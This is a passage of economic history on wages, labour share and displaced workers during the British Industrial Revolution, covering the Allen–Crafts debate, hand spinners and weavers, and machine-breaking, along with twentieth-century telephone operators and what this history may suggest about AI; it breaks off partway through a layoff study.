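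On Allen's figures, the gains went to the owners of capital. Their share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth, while the labour share fell from about 60% to about 50%. The profit rate (annual profit divided by the value of the capital invested) rose from about 10% to over 20%.

Nobody at the time added up the country's profits, so Allen calculates them as whatever remains of national income after wages and land rents. Any underestimate of wages would therefore make his profit figures too high. Business records provide a partial check. Wool and worsted firms earned between 12% and 16% on their capital in the 1850s. About half of that capital was trade credit, and Allen estimates that the other half, mainly buildings and machines, earned over 20%.

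### Why wages stalled and then rose in Allen's model

In Allen's model, workers and capital are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810. A family that moved to Manchester needed a house, a street and a drain as well as a place in a mill, and extra workers could not replace any of these.

New technology made each worker more productive, which increased the need for capital in the same way as the arrival of more workers would have done. Capital became scarce and its owners earned more from it. They then invested part of the extra profit. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all saving came from capitalists and landowners:

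**investment ÷ national income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share**

If profits and rents each make up 20% of national income, investment is 6.7% of it. If profits rise to 40% and rents fall to 10%, investment is 9.2%. Actual investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the mid-nineteenth century, capital was growing fast enough to keep up with technology and the workforce, and from then on wages rose in line with output per worker.

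Allen fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860 without specifying when wages should stall or recover, and it gets the timing about right. When he removed population growth, the stall almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many additional workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth can explain the stall only in combination with slow investment.

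He also concludes that wages could not have kept pace with output, because owners needed the income to pay for investment. That follows only if nobody else could have funded that investment. A government, for example, might have shortened the pause in wage growth by taxing land rents to build houses and drains.

### Crafts's newer figures

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts repeated the comparison in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), using better output data that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had published in 2015.

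He first corrected the old figures. Allen's own method gives a 39% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. The 12% rise in real wages comes from Charles Feinstein's estimates of earnings and living costs, but Allen had combined Feinstein's earnings with a cost-of-living index of his own, which gives a rise of 18%. These two corrections reduce the gap between output and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21, before any new data are added.

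The new data give the following levels, with 1770 set to 100. Real consumption earnings are what most people mean by real wages. The real product wage is the same pay adjusted for a different set of prices.

| | Real GDP per worker | Real consumption earnings | Real product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
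| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

In the fifty years to 1820, real consumption earnings rose by only 11.6%, but output per worker rose by only 15.9%, so there was little gain to share. The famous inventions affected a small part of the economy, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. It had its largest effect after 1850, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine.

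Even small gains in real wages were better than earlier history would have suggested. Population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. In earlier centuries, growth of more than about 0.5% a year had pushed wages down. Crafts estimates that if that pattern had continued, real wages would have fallen by about 25%.

The fair comparison is with what people would have earned without the machines. If Crafts is right, industry had already made the average worker better off during the pause in wage growth. But industrial jobs may have let people marry earlier and have more children, so without those jobs the population might have grown more slowly and put less pressure on wages.

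### Wages in bread and wages in cloth

A country whose workers make cloth and eat bread can illustrate the difference between the two measures of pay. Each worker first makes 20 yards of cloth a week. Better machines then double output, and competition halves the price of cloth. The example ignores the cost of raw cotton.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth made per worker | 20 yards | 40 yards |
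| Price of a yard of cloth | 1 shilling | half a shilling |
| Value of each worker's output | 20 shillings | 20 shillings |
| Weekly wage | 12 shillings | 12 shillings |
| Loaves the wage buys, at 1 shilling each | 12 | 12 |
| Yards of cloth the wage buys | 12 | 24 |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% |

The workers' real wage has doubled when measured in the cloth they produce, but it has not changed when measured in the bread they buy. The gain from the doubled output has gone to whoever buys the cloth. The mill owners still receive 8 shillings per worker, though someone who saw only the doubled output and the unchanged bread wage might think they had kept the whole gain.

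Many of those buyers lived abroad. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, so foreign customers received part of the benefit of British machinery.

Consumption earnings are the right measure of living standards, but Crafts argues that the labour share has to be calculated from product wages. On that basis, the labour share changed little between 1770 and 1860, while profits grew at the expense of land rents.

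| Share of national income | Labour | Land | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 61.0% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| 1840 | 59.2% | 12.5% | 28.3% |
| 1860 | 60.2% | 8.5% | 31.3% |

Crafts describes this as a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich. Allen had partly anticipated the objection about prices by also calculating the labour share in the money of the time, which requires no price index. He found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The two historians therefore disagree about the size of national income as well as how to adjust wages.

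Allen's later work supports Crafts on this point. Using tables of the number of families in each social class and their incomes, he put the labour share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts's figures also conflict with Allen's model. They show the profit rate rising from 9.8% in 1770 to 15.3% in 1800, then only to 16.9% by 1860, whereas in the model most of the increase comes after 1800, when technological progress speeds up.

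### Higher estimates of wages

Other historians think wages grew considerably faster. Crafts lists their estimates for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose by about 38% according to the new data.

| | What the series measures | Rise in real pay, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Average earnings of manual workers | 12% |
| Allen | The same earnings, with a revised price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Yearly pay of unskilled men, including board and lodging | 35.0% |
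| Clark | Wage rates, with a price index of his own | 46.5% |

Clark (2005) used wage records for building workers that span eight centuries in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*. He has since argued that workers, rather than capitalists, gained the most from the Industrial Revolution.

Allen's *Pessimism preserved* traces much of the disagreement to prices. Allen combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's price indexes, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. He also noted that wages pause even in Clark's series, though less severely.

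Clark's claim about who benefited also depends on his finding that national income grew slowly. Allen objects that Clark estimated rents from newly signed leases. When prices are rising, as they were during the wars with Napoleon, new leases cost more than old ones, so Clark may have overestimated national income in 1801 and underestimated its later growth.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided day wages because nobody knows how many days a year people worked. They collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, with most of the payments dating from between the Middle Ages and 1850. Many of these men lived with their employers, so Humphries and Weisdorf added the cost of a standard basket of food, clothing, fuel and housing to the men's cash wages.

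Their series measures what a man could earn in a year better than a day wage does, but it assumes that men on yearly contracts earned about the same as day labourers. By 1871 only 16% of hired farm workers were annual servants, so the series may be less representative of workers in the industrial period. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either Clark's wage data or theirs over the other.

### Hours of work

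Humphries and Weisdorf also used their data to estimate the length of the working year. If a man on a yearly contract earned 300 shillings and a day labourer earned one shilling a day, the labourer had to work 300 days to earn as much. He probably worked about that many days if men could choose between the two kinds of job.

Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year grew from fewer than 150 days in the medieval period to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Earlier researchers had usually assumed 250 days throughout. Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that workers probably had to work more days a year for any gains in income.

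Correcting for a longer working year could greatly reduce estimates of wage growth. If yearly pay rises by 35% but the working year grows from 250 days to 300, pay per day rises by only 12.5%. Nobody knows exactly how much the working year grew between 1780 and 1840, so this correction cannot settle which wage series is best. Allen also did not adjust output per worker for longer hours, so some of the growth he attributes to technology may have come from people working more.

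Humphries and Weisdorf find that before the nineteenth century, an unskilled man's pay alone could not support a wife and three children at a modest standard of living, which allowed an adult 2,500 calories a day. Most families also needed the earnings of women and children, and a series of men's wages doesn't show how those earnings changed.

### Deaths in the towns

Mortality records offer a way to check living standards without relying on price indexes. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport 2020) describes how life expectancy in England and Wales rose between about 1760 and 1820, then stalled until the 1870s. People therefore began to live longer while wages were barely rising, but when wages began to rise quickly after 1840, life expectancy didn't improve for another thirty years.

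Industrial towns were deadly, but towns had been at least as deadly before industry. Davenport (2021), in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, gives life expectancy in Liverpool as 28 years between 1838 and 1844, and in the 1850s about 24% of babies born there died in their first year. In the early eighteenth century, about 35% of babies in London died in their first year, and small market towns had rates similar to those of 1850s Liverpool.

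National life expectancy can stall even if every place is getting healthier. If people live to 40 in the country and 30 in towns, and the share living in towns rises from 30% to 50%, average life expectancy falls from 37 to 35, although neither place has changed. England went through a similar shift between 1801 and 1851, yet national life expectancy held steady, which suggests that conditions improved somewhere.

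Small children are the main exception. Deaths between the ages of one and four rose from about 1830 until about 1870. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney blamed neglect in fast-growing industrial towns, where they estimated life expectancy at 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter thinks conditions improved only after working men got the vote in the late 1860s and town councils had to answer to them.

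The evidence that life expectancy collapsed in the largest towns is thin. Szreter and Mooney's estimate for the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. Davenport found that young children's deaths also rose in rural areas and abroad, at about the time scarlet fever became more dangerous, so industry was probably not the main cause of the rise. Still, a family that moved from a village to Liverpool for higher pay exposed its children to much greater risks.

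### Height and diet

Adult height reflects how well people ate and how often they were ill as children. The economist Francesco Cinnirella estimates that nutrition in Britain worsened substantially between 1740 and 1865, with a partial recovery for people born between 1805 and 1814. He suggests that some families lost access to food when landowners enclosed common land, and that others lost income as cottage industry declined.

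Most of the men whose heights survive in British records had volunteered for the army or gone to prison. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017) argue in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* that this could make average height appear to fall when it hadn't. As civilian jobs improve, strong, tall men have less reason to enlist, so the average soldier gets shorter even if the average man does not. Heights rarely fell in countries that measured nearly all young men for conscription.

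Across 21 samples, mainly from North America, average height fell by about 0.2 cm between 1830 and 1890, a trivial amount. *Shrinking in a growing economy is not so puzzling after all* defends the older view that the fall was larger, putting it at 0.75 inches (1.9 cm) for a typical American man. It attributes the fall to higher food prices, which rich families could still afford.

Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport (2020) agree in *Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* that most British height data suffer from selection bias. They found an unbiased sample of men in Dorset, but it dates from 1798 and 1799, so it cannot show a trend. Heights are therefore weaker evidence for the pessimists than they once seemed.

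### Why wages rose after about 1840

Crafts's figures show how much changed after 1830.

| Growth per year | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Workforce | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Output per worker | 0.31% | 0.92% |
| Real product wage | 0.59% | 0.99% |
| Real consumption earnings | 0.15% | 1.01% |

The table supports Allen's emphasis on investment. Capital per worker grew by about 0.4% a year in the first period and 1.6% in the second, and wage growth sped up at the same time. But Allen's model, which links saving to profits, does not explain all of the additional investment. He thinks railway building in the 1840s probably also contributed. Technology also improved faster after 1830, which gave employers more output per worker to pay wages from.

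Some historians put more weight on food prices. The Corn Laws taxed imported grain until Parliament repealed them in 1846, and cheap American wheat arrived in large quantities after 1870. Allen considers both secondary, because his model reproduces the main trends without them.

Allen's model has only one kind of good, so it cannot show what happens when bread and cloth prices diverge. Between 1800 and 1830, real consumption earnings grew 0.44 percentage points a year more slowly than the product wage, because the things workers bought became more expensive relative to the things Britain made. After 1830 the two grew at almost the same rate, and this change accounts for about half of the speed-up in the growth of consumption earnings. Relative prices therefore seem to have mattered more to living standards than Allen allows, although the repeal of the Corn Laws came too late to have started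 the change.

Cheap imported food probably mattered more after 1860. Between 1860 and 1900, real wages in Allen's series grew by 1.61% a year, while output per worker grew by only 1.03%. His model also fits less well in this period, when Britain was trading and investing abroad on a much larger scale.

Lower-middle-class families increased from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, as the economy needed more clerks, shopkeepers and similar workers. These new tasks may help to explain why the labour share held up while machines were replacing some kinds of work. They don't explain why wages took off after the pause in wage growth, because most of the increase came during the pause. A series of manual wages also leaves out some of the people who did best.

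Unions and labour law came too late to start the rise in wages. Parliament gave unions a secure legal status only in 1871, and fewer than one worker in ten belonged to one before the late 1880s. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 shortened the working day for women and young people in textile mills but did not set their pay. Unions may have helped workers keep a larger share of income towards the end of the century.

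### Engels' pause in the debate about AI

Writers on AI have mostly used Allen's original numbers. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey cited the 46% and 12% figures as a warning that a long period of growth could benefit mainly the rich. In the *Washington Post* in August 2025, James Pethokoukis, who is usually optimistic about technology, feared that if AI caused a similar delay in wage growth, politicians would slow it down instead of waiting for wages to catch up.

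In December 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, replied with *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. ITIF argues that many historians reject the idea of a fifty-year wait for higher wages, that the labour share changed little between 1820 and 1870, and that war debts and bad harvests held the economy back. It also argues that output per worker grew too slowly for there to be much "for either workers or owners to capture".

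Crafts's figures support much of this. The labour share was fairly stable, and output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830. It grew by 0.92% a year between 1830 and 1860, so ITIF's figure of about 0.8% by 1860 is too low for output per worker. Crafts's data don't support the claim about owners. Total profits roughly tripled between 1770 and 1830, both because the capital stock more than doubled and because each pound of capital earned more.

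Whether workers waited fifty years for substantial wage growth depends on the wage series. In the one Crafts uses, average real earnings rose by about 0.2% a year from 1770 to 1820, a period as long as a working life. Clark's series and Humphries and Weisdorf's show a much shorter wait or none. It is therefore fair to say that average living standards may improve very slowly for a whole working life while a new technology such as AI spreads. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that owners took nearly all the gains at workers' expense.

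Allen's and Crafts's accounts also imply different effects from a faster technology. If Allen is right, rapid progress in AI could hold wages back until investors have built enough capital to go with it, and faster progress would hold them back more. If Crafts is right that Britain's main problem was slow productivity growth, faster progress would leave more income to share. Crafts warns against treating the period as a template, because Britain never experienced the sudden jump in productivity that people expect from AI.

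## Who lost and who gained when textile work was mechanised

Most wage series for the Industrial Revolution follow men, so they miss the largest group of workers whom the new machines displaced. In the 1760s women and children all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home. They fitted spinning around their other work, stopping for the harvest and resuming in winter. Spinning probably employed more people than any other work except farming. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, earned all or part of their living from it around 1770.

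### The disappearance of hand spinning

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Home spinners could not compete. They lost the cotton work first and the wool and flax later, and by the 1830s factories had taken over entirely.

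Nobody counted the unemployed at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found spinning in more than half of the places he gave information for. Frederick Eden, who surveyed the poor in 1797, found only a handful of places where women had little or only seasonal work. The next large survey came from the 1834 commission on the Poor Law, the system under which each parish supported its own poor. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14% reported no work for women, 34% reported little or irregular work, and 19% reported seasonal work. Some parishes gave both of the last two answers.

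Young and the commission may have covered different kinds of places, so Schneider also compared the places that appear in both surveys. In Young's time women had work in all of them, though in one it was little or irregular. Women spun in more than 40% of these places. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half reported only little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work.

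This method shows where work was available, but not how many women lacked it, because a parish of 100 people counts as much as one of 5,000. The method also cannot fully separate the loss of spinning from other changes, since arable farms needed fewer workers in the same period. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. The seasonal pattern is also consistent with that loss, because women had spun mostly when the farms had no work for them.

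Some former spinners became weavers, but handloom weaving in cotton added too few jobs for most of them. It grew from 108,000 workers in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. If former spinners had taken every added job, fewer than a fifth of them would have found work. An older generation of historians nonetheless thought that other textile work soon absorbed the spinners. Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate in economics, is among those who doubt that technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment.

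The factories had even fewer jobs for these women. Schneider estimates that the jobs created directly by the new machines employed under 1% of the population in 1851, and men and boys held more than half of them. Britain's population had more than doubled since 1770, so comparing the two percentages somewhat exaggerates the gap. Even so, 1% of the 1851 population was only about 200,000 people. Other trades took on some of the women, but no source records how many.

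The factory jobs paid about twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s, but many spinners lived too far from the mills to work in them. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) points out that the early mills stood beside fast rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire, while spinners lived all over the country. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could not take a mill job without moving her family to a place that offered her husband little work. Mill owners had trouble recruiting families for the same reason, and many used orphans from the workhouse instead.

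Spinning had never paid well, and a woman could hardly have supported children alone on what she earned from it. But it let some single women live independently and helped families get through the winter. Without it, wives and daughters depended on men's wages before those wages were high enough to support a family. How much a household suffered depended on who was in it. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier working paper by Schneider, dates the harm to households from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s.

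### The weavers' boom and collapse

Cheap factory yarn at first made weavers rich by the standards of working people. It increased demand for weaving, and until the 1810s almost all weavers worked on handlooms, usually at home. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver reportedly earned up to 40 shillings for a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn and needed little money to enter, so thousands took it up.

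Allen argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that the boom in hand-loom weaving helped to destroy the trade. The more weavers earned, the more a mill owner could save by replacing them, so even a fairly inefficient power loom was worth developing. If wages had stayed low, mill owners would have bought only a much better machine.

The table gives Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for the cotton industry. Pay is in old pence, of which there were 12 to a shilling.

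| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |
| Average weekly pay, both groups | 200 pence | 108 pence |

By the early 1820s weavers' real wages had fallen to about a quarter of their peak, and they kept falling. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy. Around 1800 it bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, an average of 281 pounds. By 1818–1825 the average was 103 pounds. Weavers were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline. Pay per hour fell even further, because by the 1830s many weavers worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

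The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, cannot explain the early part of the fall in pay. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and they worked little faster than a handloom. Yet average pay in the cotton industry had dropped to 150 pence by 1815, while factory pay held steady. Two other causes fit the dates better: the boom had drawn too many people into weaving, and the war with Napoleon had closed foreign markets. The number of power looms then rose to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833, by which time one boy minding two of them could produce as much as 15 hand weavers. The power loom probably did most of its damage after 1820, by keeping pay from recovering.

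### Why weavers stayed at the loom

About 240,000 people still worked handlooms in 1831, after a quarter of a century of falling pay. Most never had the option of better-paid factory work. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, and employers preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Factory workers did not outnumber handloom weavers until 1833, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*. No other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to employ the remaining weavers. The historian David Landes thought the weavers were too stubborn to give up their independence for factory work, which may be true of some of them.

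Families who stayed in weaving tried to make up the loss by weaving more. Hansard records one speaker telling Parliament that weavers had to put their children to the loom between the ages of eight and ten. Each family had good reason to do this, but together they added cloth to a market that already had too much, which probably pushed rates down again.

E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes what a weaver stood to lose by going into a mill. In the cottages, children wound bobbins, the older ones helped at the loom, and the family ate together when it chose. Work there "did not prevent conversation or singing". In the mill, an overseer and a bell set the working hours, and a man became "a servant or a 'hand'". Thompson also argued that the move shifted power to employers. Weavers had sold cloth to merchants and could look for another buyer, whereas mill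 owners in a district often agreed not to hire anyone who had left a rival.

By 1820 the average factory worker earned a quarter more than the average handloom weaver. This gap can show how much weavers valued their freedom only if they could have had factory jobs. Brown (1990) has better evidence that conditions mattered. Using earnings data from 1835, he found that power-loom weavers needed substantial extra pay to put up with high rents and poor sanitation in the towns. Allowing for this removes up to a quarter of the improvement in factory workers' living standards by 1850. When he included handloom weavers, he found that cotton workers as a whole were no better off until the 1840s.

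### The people who gained

Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7% or 8% in 1811–1813. Annual exports of cotton goods rose from £0.8 million to £18.7 million in thirty years. Some mill owners became very rich, such as Richard Arkwright, who made his fortune from spinning machinery. Samuel Crompton died poor, although his spinning mule was eventually used more than Arkwright's machines.

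No complete record of the industry's profits survives, so nobody can say how much mill owners gained as a group. Historians also disagree about how long the high profits lasted. *Prices and profits in cotton textiles during the Industrial revolution* outlines one view, that secrecy and a shortage of finance stopped rivals from copying new machines quickly and so kept innovators' profits high. Acemoglu and Johnson describe a fiercely competitive trade in which the big profits went to the few who could win customers and defend their patents. The faster rivals copied a machine, the more of the gain passed from owners to buyers of cloth.

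Factory spinners gained mainly when they were hired. A woman who moved from a spinning wheel to a mill in the 1790s might have doubled her pay, but the real pay of cotton factory workers fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820 and grew little from then until about 1850. Mechanics found new work repairing the machines, but far too little to replace the lost weaving work.

Buyers of cloth were the most numerous winners, and each gained a little. A family that spent a tenth of its income on clothes would be 5% better off if clothing prices halved. Weavers could buy cheaper clothes too, but they had lost more than half their pay. Many buyers lived abroad, as did some of the losers, including Indian textile workers and the enslaved people who grew America's cotton.

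### Petitions to Parliament

Weavers first asked for a legal minimum wage. In May 1808 the MP George Rose proposed a bill to set a minimum rate per piece in the districts that had petitioned. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that he did not believe in the principle but that both the weavers and their employers wanted it.

Almost every speaker opposed Rose's bill. Davies Giddy argued that high pay had drawn too many people into weaving, and that a minimum wage would encourage parents to raise still more children as weavers. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer, blamed the closing of foreign markets and predicted that employers would dismiss many of their weavers. He also doubted that more than a few employers supported the bill. Rose withdrew it the same day.

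The warning about dismissals was reasonable, since a minimum wage would have raised the price of cloth when it was already hard to sell. But employers did not clearly oppose the idea. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, reports that one witness told Parliament in 1808 that the smaller manufacturers in his town had generally petitioned for it. A weavers' petition of 1834 suggests why. According to Hansard, the weavers stated that any one manufacturer could cut wages and "all the other manufacturers must follow". A legal minimum would have protected employers who wanted to pay more from rivals who cut wages.

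MPs rejected a minimum wage for weavers, and in 1811 a committee also refused to compensate them with public money. According to Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, the committee reasoned that a grant to one distressed trade would raise "expectations unbounded in extent" and discourage people from moving to other work. When the House took up the report, Giddy said that workers in a declining trade could only accept lower pay or find something else to do. Hansard's account of the debate also records that 25,400 people in and around Manchester had received parish relief that year.

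Two years later Parliament repealed the old laws under which magistrates could set wages. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and weavers had no legal right to bargain as a group, so they could do little to change MPs' minds. Hansard notes that 10,000 people in and around Bolton petitioned for help in 1834, and that magistrates, clergy and 45 manufacturers sent petitions of their own. A Commons committee then recommended regulating wages, but Parliament never did so.

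### Machine-breaking

Spinners and their families attacked machines in the 1770s. A 1780 pamphlet proposed taxing the machines instead, perhaps the first proposal to tax automation. The best-known attacks began in 1811, when stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire broke frames in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Wool finishers in Yorkshire and cotton workers in Lancashire followed, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In 1826 starving weavers in east Lancashire rioted against the power looms. Many had already sold nearly everything they owned except the loom, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*.

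The machine-breakers may have opposed only some machines. Schneider and Vipond draw on the economist Alessandro Nuvolari, who argued that machine-breakers were trying to steer technology away from kinds that made skills worthless and forced people into factories. The spinners' complaints to Parliament in 1780 support his argument. The spinners said that the small spinning jenny was in the hands of the poor, while the patent machines were generally in the hands of the rich.

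The largest rising was against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, many in the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. The risings involved some of the same rural families who had lost their winter spinning work.

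Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of those parishes and in 13.6% of the others. Winter unemployment was also higher where the machines had spread (7.6% compared with 5.5%).

Parishes with threshing machines might have rioted more for some other reason, so Caprettini and Voth looked for something that affected only the use of machines. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred not to grow wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines, and in 1830–1832 they also had fewer riots. Before 1830, they had been no less prone to unrest than other parishes. This is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots, provided that wheat districts had no other grievance of their own in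 1830, such as a worse harvest.

The same study suggests that whether labourers had other ways to make a living mattered as much as the machines. In parishes near a manufacturing town, where labourers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in parishes further away. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons and labourers could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because Caprettini and Voth could not use the soil test on the smaller groups.

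Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Soldiers put down the rising, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. None of the risings won compensation for the workers who had lost their jobs to the machines.

### Poor relief before and after 1834

Parish relief was the only regular support the losers received. Before 1834 many parishes topped up low wages, and weavers in Lancashire came to rely on this even in fairly good years. Because the money came from a local property tax, a parish in Suffolk had to support its former spinners without any contribution from the Lancashire mill owners whose yarn had replaced theirs.

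Spending on relief rose steeply, and in 1834 Parliament passed the New Poor Law to reduce it. Its drafters wanted people who were fit to work to get help only inside a workhouse, where conditions were deliberately harsh, although many districts kept giving some relief outside. Humphries and Schneider describe half-hearted attempts to move families to the factory towns. The main aim was to change how poor people behaved by encouraging them to marry later and have fewer children, which did nothing to replace the lost work.

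### What happened to their children

According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in 1811 that weavers could not afford to educate their children, and in 1834 another speaker said that many weavers were too badly clothed to send their children to school. Factories gave many children work, but did not always improve their prospects. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) finds that child workers remained valuable to mills until at least the middle of the nineteenth century, despite early laws meant to limit their use.

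Young people had one advantage over their parents, since they could enter a new trade at the beginning. When machines took over bootmaking later in the century, about 150,000 jobs disappeared and 142,000 new ones appeared. Schneider and Vipond report that the old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs, so they must have gone to others, many of them presumably younger.

No study follows weavers' children through their working lives. The nearest evidence comes from *Like Father Like Son* (Zhu, 2024), which linked census records of English fathers and sons between 1851 and 1911. It found that 60% to 70% of a father's advantage or disadvantage in occupational status passed to his son. If this applied to weavers, a man whose status fell 10% below the average would have a son 6% or 7% below it. The estimate covers families of all kinds, so it cannot show how much the power loom contributed to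 the disadvantage of weavers' sons.

The evidence that the loss also affected later generations is stronger for the spinners. A girl who was ten in 1780 would have been 64 in 1834, when her granddaughters might have been looking for work in a parish that had none for women. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning is probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. But his surveys end in the 1830s, and changes in law, custom and family life over the two centuries also affected whether women worked for pay.

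## Losses of displaced workers from the telephone exchange to AI

Economists can follow workers displaced in the twentieth century through the rest of their lives, which nobody did for the handloom weavers, by linking censuses or tax records that show the same person years apart. They still have to estimate what displaced workers would have earned if their jobs had lasted, usually by comparing them with similar people who kept their jobs.

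### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began replacing them with dial telephones and mechanical switches, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates the change in each city using company archives and thousands of newspaper articles.

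Similar towns often switched to dial service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in 1924, while Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, got it in 1939. What happened to operators in Lowell therefore shows roughly what would have happened to those in Lawrence if the Lawrence exchange had stayed manual.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced operators from one census to the next, ten years later, in cities of up to 100,000 people. Women were hard to trace because most changed their names when they married, so the economists used family trees from a genealogy website. They compared each operator with women in her neighbourhood of similar age, race and family situation who did other work. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how much dial service lowered an operator's chances of each outcome. The ranges come from two versions of the comparison.

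| Age before the change | Still a telephone operator ten years later | Working at all ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 5 lower | 3–4 lower |
| 21–25 | 7–8 lower | about 3 lower, but uncertain |
| 26 and over | 12–14 lower | 7 lower |

Many of the youngest women would have left the switchboard within ten years anyway. Older operators were more likely to have made a career of it, and more than half of those who lost that career stopped working altogether. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those from cities with dial service were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The census didn't record pay until 1940, so this estimate relies on what women in each occupation typically earned that year. It misses anyone who took a pay cut without changing occupation.

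Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%, which removed about 2% of all jobs held by white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. Yet the share of these women who had jobs did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more worked in restaurants, which paid less. The limited wage data show no sign that pay fell for young women in general.

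Dial switching did little to raise productivity, so the productivity effect cannot explain where the new jobs came from. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. They think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, which is an example of the reinstatement effect. This effect was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less reason to hire anyone.

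The slow pace of automation also helped the recovery. Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, but *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work. A woman who could no longer become an operator in 1930 could learn to type, because no machine was taking over typing at the same time, whereas AI may affect both kinds of work at once.

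### Long-tenured workers after mass layoffs

The best-known measurements of displaced workers' lost earnings come from Pennsylvania. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used employers' quarterly reports of workers' pay from 1974 to 1986. They selected people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years by 1980 and then left a firm whose workforce had shrunk by 30% or more. Most had probably been laid off, since few would have chosen that moment to quit. The study compared them with workers who stayed with one employer throughout.

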